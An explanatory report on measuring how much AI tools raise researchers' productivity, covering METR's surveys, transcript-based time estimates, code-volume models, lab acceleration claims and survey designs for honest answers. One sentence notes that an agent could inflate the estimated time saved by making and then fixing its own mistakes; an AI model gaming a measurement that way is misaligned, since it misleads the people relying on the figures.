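Some of the mismatch could occur even if respondents answered accurately, because value may not grow in proportion to time. Suppose a researcher without AI would do her most important work first and produce 60% of last month's value in a month. At that rate, the remaining 40% would take another two thirds of a month, but it might take a whole month if it had to come from less important work. She would then correctly answer "60%" and "two months", which imply factors of 1.67 and 2.

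Respondents may also find it hard to convert between the two scales. "Two months" is a natural way to say that AI helps a lot. The equivalent answer to the fraction question is 50%, which means that half of last month's value would disappear without AI, and a skilled professional may be reluctant to say that. If she answers 70% instead, her uplift drops to 1.43x. Large gains are even more awkward to express as fractions, because every uplift above 5x corresponds to a fraction below 20%. METR didn't test either explanation.

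The copies answers were also unexpected, because METR did not find them clearly higher than the months answers. Respondents may do work that several people can easily share. They may also have ignored the effort of coordinating, or repeated their number from one question in the next. METR found that people differed over which value question was most intuitive, but using each person's answer to their preferred question gave broadly similar results.

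Speed did come out higher than value, as the theory predicts. METR had expected a bigger difference, though, because it thought many people would be using AI for Cadillac tasks such as small websites. Its example is someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, her speed uplift is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

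although the website may add very little to the value of her week.

The result only weakly supports the theory. The median for speed is 1.5 times the highest median for value, but the highest median for value is 1.4 times the lowest. Because rewording a question about value can change the answer by that much, it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from people doing less valuable tasks.

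### From 1.3x to 2.5x

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of about 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR considers these plausible estimates of what its participants believe, which doesn't mean that the beliefs are accurate.

Some forecasters care more about the growth in such figures than about their level. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will be able to replace human programmers at AI companies partly by extrapolating uplift minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference. It uses Anthropic's staff surveys and argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate should be informative unless the exaggeration has been increasing.

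In METR's survey, uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. Respondents expected slower growth over the next year, to only 1.5, a rate at which it would double in about 20 months. One forecaster's median estimate for the AI Futures Project's model puts the current doubling time at five months.

A constant bias leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it inflates the gain over no AI (uplift minus one) by the same proportion each time. If respondents instead overstate the whole factor by a fifth, their 1.3x and 2x would really be about 1.08x and 1.67x, and the gain would have risen eightfold in the year instead of a little over threefold. Forecasters can't assume that the bias cancels out without knowing what form it takes.

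Another weakness of the survey's series is that all three numbers come from the same questionnaire. For the March 2025 figure, respondents had to remember how they worked a year earlier, when most had not started using agents, and imagine doing that work without AI. Anyone who knew that the models had improved could report rising uplift without remembering much. METR's filter also treated falling uplift as a sign of poor data. This was the second most common flag, but METR removed only ten responses, so it can't have changed the medians much.

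### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. METR treats this as a sign that most people answered with some care, but not as evidence that they were right. It points out that respondents may have noticed the questions were similar and adjusted their answers to match.

The answers to all the value questions depend on the same estimate of how much the respondent would get done in a month without AI. Suppose a programmer believes she would get half as much done, when she would actually get 80% as much done. Her answers of two months, two copies and one half all imply a 2x uplift, but her real uplift is 1.25x.

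Self-reports from different people can agree without being accurate. METR notes that the 1.3x its respondents recalled for March 2025 is close to the 32% speedup that developers perceived in its first trial, which was centred on the same month. (The 32% corresponds to the forecasts they made before starting their tasks.) Only the trial measured the actual effect, and AI made those developers 19% slower. The survey covered other people and other work, and it asked about value, so its respondents may really have gained 30%. But the agreement between the two figures doesn't show that the survey's respondents were better judges than the trial's developers.

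The 2x reported for March 2026 matches the median among Anthropic's staff in the Opus 4.6 survey, which METR presents as consistency with earlier self-reports. But if technical workers share an impression of how much AI helps them, two surveys will produce the same number whether or not that impression is correct.

### Seven people who reported 10x

METR looked closely at seven respondents who answered at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work that two of them had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated the change in value. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit its own sense of what agents could do. It believed that a fifth had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

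So METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for anyone. This is weaker evidence about the typical answer, because METR checked only the highest claims, as Anthropic had done with the research contributions that staff credited to Mythos Preview. Seven people out of 349 also have almost no effect on a median. METR acknowledges that such reviews leave a lot of room for the researchers' own biases.

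METR concluded from this review that averages as high as those in the survey were not implausible, but that respondents might well have given lower answers if they had thought for longer. Many respondents complained of survey fatigue, so the length of the questionnaire may have made them less likely to think carefully.

### The lower answers of METR's own staff

People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains, as did people at startups. METR's own employees reported the smallest changes in value of any group it examined. METR offers four possible reasons:

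- They know about the perception gap in METR's earlier trial and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about it and have corrected too much.
- Their work involves different tasks.
- They have less freedom to move to tasks where AI would help them most.

METR leans weakly towards the first. An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, goes further and describes METR's research staff as the people "most calibrated on the perception bias" that METR had documented. The survey can't support that claim, because nobody recorded how much METR's staff got done with and without AI.

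The first two explanations would look the same in the data. An employee might first think that AI doubles the value of her work, then remember that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5, divide by that, and answer 1.33x. Her answer is right if her first impression was as inflated as theirs, but too low if the tools of 2026 really have doubled the value of her work. Either way, she has anchored on a result from different people using older models, which lowered her answer.

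Differences in who replied could also explain part of the gap. METR's employees responded at a much higher rate than the people it emailed, so their group probably includes people with no strong feelings about AI. Outside METR, such people may have ignored the email. The outside groups would then contain a higher share of enthusiasts and report larger gains, even if METR's staff were no better than anyone else at judging their own productivity.

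### Giving up 29% of salary

If AI really doubles the value of people's work, they might make large sacrifices to keep it. When METR asked about this, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month.

That is roughly what the lowest value estimate would imply if pay were proportional to value. Someone with an uplift of 1.4x who loses access to AI loses 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the value of her work. At 2x she would lose half. But METR points out that pay isn't proportional to value, because most of what an employee produces goes to the employer. An engineer on a fixed salary might lose no pay if she were half as productive for a month, so she would have little financial reason to pay for the tools. She might pay a lot, though, for a tool that saves no time but spares her tedious work.

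The figure is also uncertain. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each respondent's employer and location instead of asking for them, and checked only some of the estimates. Answers varied so widely that some people claimed they would pay more than their estimated wage. METR finds this result broadly consistent with the reported uplift but considers the evidence weak.

### What METR recommends

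METR mainly advises AI companies to define the quantity they want to measure before asking about it, and to ask about value instead of speed. Even an accurate answer about value would be only a proxy for AI progress, according to METR, because it leaves out research that AI carries out by itself and changes in how a company organises its work.

METR also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, about the gains among employees at their company. It thinks their answers might be better grounded and less biased, since they are closer to being experts on whether AI tools are worth the money. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt preferred employees who understand the kinds of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, whatever their job. Neither kind of expertise guarantees a good estimate, since economists and machine-learning specialists predicted the result of METR's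 first trial less accurately than the developers did.

In its next survey, METR would first ask fewer questions. It would also give the question about giving up AI real consequences by taking away some respondents' access for a month. When the choice is hypothetical, respondents can claim that AI is worth 29% of their salary without giving anything up. METR would also ask what employers would accept in return for losing the tools, and ask workers to value other aids, such as the internet or their calendar, for comparison. If a worker's answers for AI, the internet and a calendar added up to more than her salary, METR would have reason to doubt her answer for AI.

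METR also wants to ask staff at the major AI companies the same questions and to survey the 349 respondents again later. In March 2027, it could compare the 2.5x uplift they forecast with the uplift they report then. This would show how well they predicted their own answers, but METR would still need recorded work to check whether either number is right.

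## Estimates from transcripts and code counts

Coding agents save a transcript of each session, and software repositories save every change. With these records, researchers can see what people did with AI, and roughly how long they spent on it, without relying on memory. But the records don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Some researchers have a language model estimate that time from the transcript or the finished code. Others count how much code people produce, but this doesn't measure how valuable the extra code is.

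### Seven people's sessions with Claude Code

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published a prototype of the transcript method. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of METR's technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, she calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng used the transcripts to calculate the time each person spent with AI. She divided each day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. She counted each window only once, even if several sessions were running, so two tasks that a programmer finishes side by side in an hour count as one hour of work. This avoids a problem in METR's late-2025 trial, where developers had difficulty logging overlapping tasks.

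The windows are still a rough measure. If a programmer sends a message at 10:02, reads the resulting code and replies at 10:47, the method counts only 20 of the 45 minutes. It therefore undercounts long reviews, which makes AI look faster than it is. The method can also overcount. If someone spends an hour mostly doing something else but types one line every ten minutes, it counts the full hour.

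To estimate the time without AI, Deng had GPT-4o summarise what the agent did in each session. GPT-5 then used the summaries and code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng told GPT-5 to exclude time for failed or abandoned requests, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that such an engineer wouldn't have made. Without the rule about bugs, an agent could have raised the estimate by making mistakes and fixing them.

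The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six. Deng can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings, or whether the additional tasks were worth much. But she points out that METR's first trial had developers complete tasks one at a time, so it may have understated what people can gain from AI. She suggests that future trials let participants work on several tasks at once.

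### Checking the model's estimates

Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person did so for eight transcripts using only the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the model came within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. Anthropic had reported lower correlations for software tasks from an issue tracker, 0.67 for people's estimates and less than 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

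The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody repeated the 34 tasks without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' forecasts for tasks without AI matched the recorded times only moderately well. A model that matched such guesses perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

Random errors should largely cancel out over hundreds of transcripts per person, but a consistent bias would not. If the model's time estimates were all double the correct length, the 13x would be 6.5x and the 1.5x would be 0.75x, a slowdown. Deng considers the method precise enough to distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, a modest claim that is probably fair.

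She also found signs that the estimates were too long. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was higher than the human one. The model tended to treat a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a later session undid the work or tried the same thing again. And staff usually do the kinds of task they specialise in, which they would finish faster than the generic engineer described in the model's instructions.

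As a further check, Deng asked several staff members how many times faster they had completed a day's Claude Code work than they would have without the tool. They answered at the end of that day or the start of the next. All their answers were below the model's estimates, and most were below the 90% confidence interval.

Here the self-reports were lower than the figure from the records. Both depend on an estimate of the time the work would have taken without AI, so the difference doesn't establish a perception gap. The staff had an advantage over the model because they knew how fast they normally work and whether the code was good. But, as in METR's survey of technical workers, they may have lowered their answers because they knew about the early-2025 result. If they overcorrected, the true figure is somewhere between their answers and the model's estimate.

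### From 4x on some tasks to 2.5x for the day

Deng calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on a person's uplift because, even if the model's estimates were perfect, people would use Claude Code mainly for tasks where they expected it to help. In her example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the researcher's uplift for the whole day is 2.5x.

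Task substitution reduces the figure further. One staff member judged that about three and a half of eight pull requests were work they wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If the same were true of the researcher's coding, she would otherwise have done only about 8.5 of the 16 hours of work. If the extra work was worthless, her uplift would then be (8.5 + 4)/8, or about 1.6x. The extra work probably had some value, so her uplift in value would be between 1.6x and 2.5x, well below the 4x in the transcripts.

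The bound is soft, meaning it can fail. Suppose the researcher spends only two hours in meetings and another two hours writing documents with a chatbot, work that Claude Code's transcripts don't record. If the chatbot makes her write more than seven times as fast, her uplift for the whole day exceeds 4x. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the seven people in her study.

### From chat logs to the whole economy

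Deng's definition of the time savings factor comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time for individual tasks by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. Even the time with AI is an estimate, because a chat log doesn't show how long the user spent afterwards checking a memo or correcting a translation.

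Tamkin and McCrory then worked out what these savings could mean for the US economy. As METR summarises the calculation, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, with tasks weighted by wages. The gain in output is then roughly

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

or about 17% with the unrounded inputs. The logarithm comes from assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks and get more of them done. If they kept producing tasks in the old proportions instead, the gain would be only about 10%.

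METR objects that an O*NET task is really a group of many tasks. Translating documents, for example, includes asking Claude to put a paragraph into French. Claude may well make that task five times faster, but this doesn't mean it makes all of a translator's work five times faster. People ask for help with the parts that AI does well, and shift their work towards those parts once they take less time.

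Suppose a translator used to spend ten hours a week on written documents, and AI speeds up two of those hours fivefold and the rest not at all. Her old work now takes 8.4 hours, so the speedup across all ten hours of work is 1.19x. If that were typical of the 11%, the formula would give a gain of about 2% instead of 17%. She could gain more by doing more of the work that AI speeds up, but how much more depends on the value of that work, which the chat logs don't record. METR concludes that a very high speedup on the observed requests is compatible with a very small increase in value.

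The objection shows that 17% could be far too high, but it doesn't establish that it is, because nobody in this exchange measured how much of each task group AI speeds up. Anthropic recognised part of the problem in its article, which mentions that people are more likely to bring Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to a public repository, which has no transcripts or record of working hours. It analysed 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce each merged pull request without AI, and used the median. It divided those hours among the days when the contributor worked on the code, according to the repository's timestamps.

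Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided. If the estimates are right, anyone who exceeds that limit must have had help, even though Epoch AI doesn't know how long the person worked.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | With at least 12 hours of estimated work | With at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
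| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the rise from 2% to 8% over the year, the 2% figure is based on only two contributor-days. The increase since late 2025 is better evidence because each quarter in that period has several hundred contributor-days.

The level is much less certain than the trend. The three models' estimates ranked pull requests by size in nearly the same order, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimate is double the true value, a 24-hour day is really a 12-hour day, which a determined engineer can manage without AI. Someone who works on a change for three days but commits it all on the third will also seem to have done three days' work in one. These errors could explain some of the impossible days, but they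 wouldn't produce a rising trend unless they grew over time.

Epoch AI treats its estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. It also says METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to these estimates, because Epoch AI's models were given code changes instead of full transcripts. The 8% refers to exceptional days; on about 75% of contributor-days in the latest quarter, the estimate was below 12 hours, though contributors may also have spent part of those days on meetings, reviews or other repositories.

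### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged. Measuring the eightfold increase doesn't require estimating how long work would have taken without AI, because Anthropic can compare its engineers' output with that of their counterparts before coding agents existed. However, it is hard to tell how much more research the extra code represents.

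Kwa tried to do this with a standard economic model. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, N the amount of everything else (reading, thinking, discussing results), and β the share of time that coding took before AI. The value of the research is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the code by 8 and leaves everything else unchanged, the value rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, which gives

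8^0.5 = 2.83

The result depends heavily on β. It would be 1.87x if coding had taken 30% of the time and 4.29x if it had taken 70%, and it would fall below 2x if coding had taken less than a third. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The calculation was meant to avoid self-reports, but it still relies on an impression of how people spend their time, which a company could replace with records.

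The estimate is much less sensitive to how well code can substitute for other research work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simple version) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers will spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code substitutes well for other work, they will code nearly all day, so a smaller speedup explains the same output. The uplift is almost the same in both cases. Kwa points out that this is partly a coincidence, since the effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

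AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate drops to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

### When more code is not more research

In the simple version, a researcher needs the equivalent of four times as much useful code for a 2x uplift. Kwa's conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x is therefore wrong if the eightfold figure overstates the increase in useful code by more than a factor of two. He considers three ways this could happen.

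The first is verbosity. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's central guess is that Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The simple formula would then give 2.1x, and the version that separates important from unimportant code would give 1.8x to 2.1x.

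Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because most of the increase came after late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level then, and rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The argument is reasonable, but as he acknowledges, researchers who produce that much code may stop reading it, and unread code can become more bloated.

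Code can also be concise but have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half of Anthropic's new code were worth only a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold increase would again be equivalent to about a 4.4-fold increase, and uplift would be 2.1x. In the model, each additional line is already worth less than the one before, so a separate discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts.

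Such work isn't always trivial. Anthropic describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The company evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, or it would have assigned someone to make them. They could still have been valuable, but neither the number of lines of code nor the four-year estimate measures their value.

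Finally, researchers may spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Suppose a researcher used to code for four hours a day and do other work for four, and now codes for six and does other work for two. Her code output is eight times what it was, but her other output has halved. The simple model gives √(8 × 0.5), an uplift of 2x instead of 2.83x. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, and METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that assumption. He attributes the misjudgement in that trial partly to inexperience with AI, whereas Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

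Kwa concludes that 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate, and that uplift would be below 2x only if at least one of these problems had a very large effect. But the problems compound. If code is 1.83 times as long and half of it has a tenth of the usual value, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.4-fold and uplift to about 1.55x. However, his calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83x would become 3.22x, and the 1.55x about 1.8x. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

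His estimate also relies partly on surveys. He dismisses the possibility that AI speeds up only trivial code by citing the gains of around 2x that people reported to METR. He also treats the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff as a hint that AI helps with more than code, though he discounts it because it is self-reported. The similarity between his 2.5x estimate and the survey results is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if he had used only records.

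### The pace of progress at Google and Anthropic

Companies can also measure how fast their models improve, which is closer to what they want to know than the amount of code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures.

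The following month, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. A count of what AI produced could therefore have suggested faster progress than Google found.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) adds that he also credited it with faster releases.

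The two statements can both be true. AI could do much of the work behind new models while the overall rate of improvement stays the same, for example because discoveries are getting harder. A company can also release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Or the pace may have changed since the period the October report covers. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is an executive's impression of what caused his company's success, so it deserves the same caution as a researcher's estimate of her own speed.

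Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's autumn assessment estimated that the pace had roughly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

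As a rough calculation, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast. By Kwa's version of Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to an individual researcher uplift of about 2.5x. The same steps with the 1.4x figure give about 1.6x. The first result matches Kwa's central estimate and the second is close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x from the spring, so the records of Anthropic's progress don't yet show which estimate is more accurate.

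The calculation also depends on the 80%, which is METR's judgement about how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI. Capability indexes and timestamps don't depend on anyone's memory, but researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without AI. When they use code counts, they also have to estimate the value of what people produced with it.

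## Survey designs that could correct the error

The way to improve a survey depends on why its answers are wrong. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged their own speed. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, they may have been answering a different question from the one readers had in mind. The 2% who replied to METR's emails about its 2026 survey may not resemble the other 98%. Some workers may also report a larger gain than they believe they made, because they think their employer wants to hear it.

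Several well-known survey techniques make respondents more likely to report what they believe, but they can't correct a sincere mistake, such as a developer's belief that AI cut her working time by 20% when it increased it by 19%.

| Design | Error it could reduce | Tested on AI uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect questions | Knowing exaggeration | No, only on whether people use AI |
| Payment for accurate answers | Exaggeration, carelessness | Only on forecasts of a trial's result, with no unpaid group for comparison |
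| Bayesian truth serum | Exaggeration, carelessness | No |
| Diaries and reconstructed days | Misremembered hours, confusion about which tasks count | Used in AI studies, but not checked against measured uplift |
| Feedback on forecasts | Misperception | No, only on how long tasks take |
| Follow-up of people who didn't reply | Unrepresentative respondents | No |
| Access lottery | Exaggeration of how much the tools matter | No |
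| Measurement of a random subsample | Misperception, exaggeration | No, though METR's first trial measured all 16 respondents |

### Workers who exaggerate on purpose

*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. Most other evidence of dishonesty concerns people's use of AI or their skill with it. In a survey covered in BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are*, 16% of workers admitted that they sometimes pretend to use AI. According to Miami Herald's *The AI skills bubble*, 63% of 1,500 full-time US workers said in April 2026 that they had exaggerated or lied about their AI skills, and 64% said their employer had never tried to check. Workers who pretend to use AI would find it hard to say in a staff survey that it saves them no time.

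Workers may be lying less about AI and becoming sincerely overconfident instead. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 US workers for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026. In 2026, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try, and half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand. WalkMe concludes that workers have become more comfortable, not more deceptive. The evidence is weak because people may also lie about having lied. But if WalkMe is right, techniques that encourage honesty will correct less of the error than they would have a year earlier.

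Usage records don't solve the problem, because workers can inflate those too. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 workers by their use of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that some staff ran software just to raise their totals. Amazon told staff that the numbers wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but some thought managers were watching anyway. Staff may be just as sceptical of a company's promise that their survey answers won't affect them, which is a reason to have an outside body collect the answers and keep the names.

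In other settings, people play down their use of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found in experiments that workers relied on AI less when others could see them using it, and performed worse as a result. Evaluators did penalise AI use, counting three extra uses of AI advice against a worker slightly more than one wrong answer.

*Underreporting of AI use* looked for the same reluctance by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% admitted to using AI, but the figure was almost 90% when the question was about other students, as the researcher Alex Imas explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. Some of this gap could arise without dishonesty, since a student who never uses AI can truthfully say that others do. A company could ask staff how much AI speeds up a typical colleague. That might remove the wish to look good,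 but they would have to guess about work they see even less of than their own.

A list experiment hides individual answers by asking people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Some people's lists include an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, randomly assigned 2,500 online participants to a two-list version or to a direct question. The sensitive statement was about having used AI to help complete a paid online study.

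A list experiment on uplift might include the statement "AI makes me at least twice as productive". But the method needs far more people than most staff surveys have. If 130 people answer, as in Anthropic's poll, and the number of statements they agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated share has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about four for a direct question. List experiments also sometimes fail to improve accuracy, because the format confuses people or makes the subject seem more sensitive than it is.

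### Paying for accurate answers

Employers or researchers could pay people according to how close their answers come to the truth. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the payment falls with the square of the error. Glenn Brier proposed a rule of this kind in 1950 to give weather forecasters a reason to state their honest opinion. For uplift, it could be

payment = a − b(r − x)²

where r is the speedup factor a person reports, x is the factor that researchers later measure for her, and a and b are fixed amounts of money. She doesn't know x when she answers. If μ is the average of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, and σ² is their variance, then

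payment she expects = a − b[(r − μ)² + σ²]

Only the term (r − μ)² depends on her answer, and it is zero when she reports μ. So she expects to earn the most by stating her true belief.

Suppose a is $100, b is $400, and a developer thinks her speedup factor is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5. If she reports the average, 1.25, she is off by 0.25 in either case and earns $75. If she reports 1.5 to impress her employer, she earns either $100 or nothing, which is $50 on average. But if researchers measure a factor of 0.84, as in METR's early-2025 trial, her honest answer of 1.25 earns only $33. She would have earned $100 by answering 0.84, but her beliefs gave her no reason to do so.

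The rule also requires a measurement, but a company doesn't need to measure everyone. After the staff answer, it can randomly choose a tenth of them to measure and pay only those people, at ten times the rate. The people being measured can still influence the result. Someone who reported that AI makes her twice as fast could make the measurement agree by working slowly whenever she isn't allowed to use AI.

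People don't always respond to such payments as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, so that a person's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. When participants had full information about the incentives, error rates were above 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. They were more truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. In the published version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that the false reports were biased towards the centre. In an uplift survey, this bias could make the most extreme answers more moderate and make people seem better calibrated than they are. It may therefore be better to tell people that honest answers earn the most, without showing them the formula.

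Large payments do little to correct people's mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered very high rewards to some of the 1,236 Nairobi college students in their experiments. These students took 40% longer to respond but performed at most slightly better. One of the four errors the researchers studied was poor reasoning about hypothetical situations, and developers need the same kind of reasoning to imagine last month's work without AI.

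Two studies described earlier used payment in settings closer to AI uplift. In METR's first trial, the outside forecasters were offered money for accuracy but were still less accurate than the developers. Fernandes and colleagues paid for accurate self-assessment only in their second study. People using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems in the first study and 3.8 in the second. Neither comparison isolates the effect of payment, since the groups also differed in other ways, but payment didn't eliminate the error.

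### The Bayesian truth serum

Scoring rules need a correct answer to compare with the reported one. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method for questions where nobody can check the answer, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of people will choose each option. An answer's score is

score = log(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

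where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn money, and answers that turn out less common lose it.

This rule encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether AI makes you at least twice as productive, and believers expect 60% of respondents to answer "yes" while doubters expect 40%. A believer knows that doubters make lower predictions, so she expects the average prediction to be about 51%. Since she expects the actual share to be 60%, she thinks "yes" will be more common than predicted, which would earn her a score of 0.16. She would expect to lose 0.16 by answering "no". A doubter reasons the same way about "no", so both expect to score highest by telling the truth.

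Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method with lists of names and terms, a third of which they had invented. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken. In one experiment, 117 students took the survey under different incentives:

| | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
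| No special incentive | 58% | 24% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| 25 cents for each item recognised | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum and 25 cents for each item | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum removed most of the exaggeration, even when the researchers paid people to exaggerate. In another experiment, people took almost a minute longer over a six- or seven-minute survey, so the method may also reduce careless answers. It also worked on people who were given no explanation of the payments and could only learn from seeing what each answer earned.

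However, the truth serum did not correct some sincere mistakes. Even with it, 54% of people claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that sounds like "interjection". Weaver and Prelec think many of them really believed it was a word. A shared overestimate of AI uplift would persist in the same way. Most of the developers in METR's first trial could have answered honestly that AI sped them up, and the truth serum would have given them no reason to reconsider.

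The truth serum has another weakness when used within a company. Its scoring rewards honest answers if people expect others to be honest, but it also permits other stable outcomes, and colleagues who discuss the survey could settle on one of them. Nobody appears to have used the method to ask about AI uplift.

### Diaries and same-day estimates

People often misremember how they spent their time. In 1994, John Robinson and Ann Bostrom compared Americans' estimates of their weekly working hours with time diaries and found that the people who claimed the longest weeks overstated them the most. Random error alone would produce some of this pattern, because people whose estimates happen to be too high are more likely to claim long weeks.

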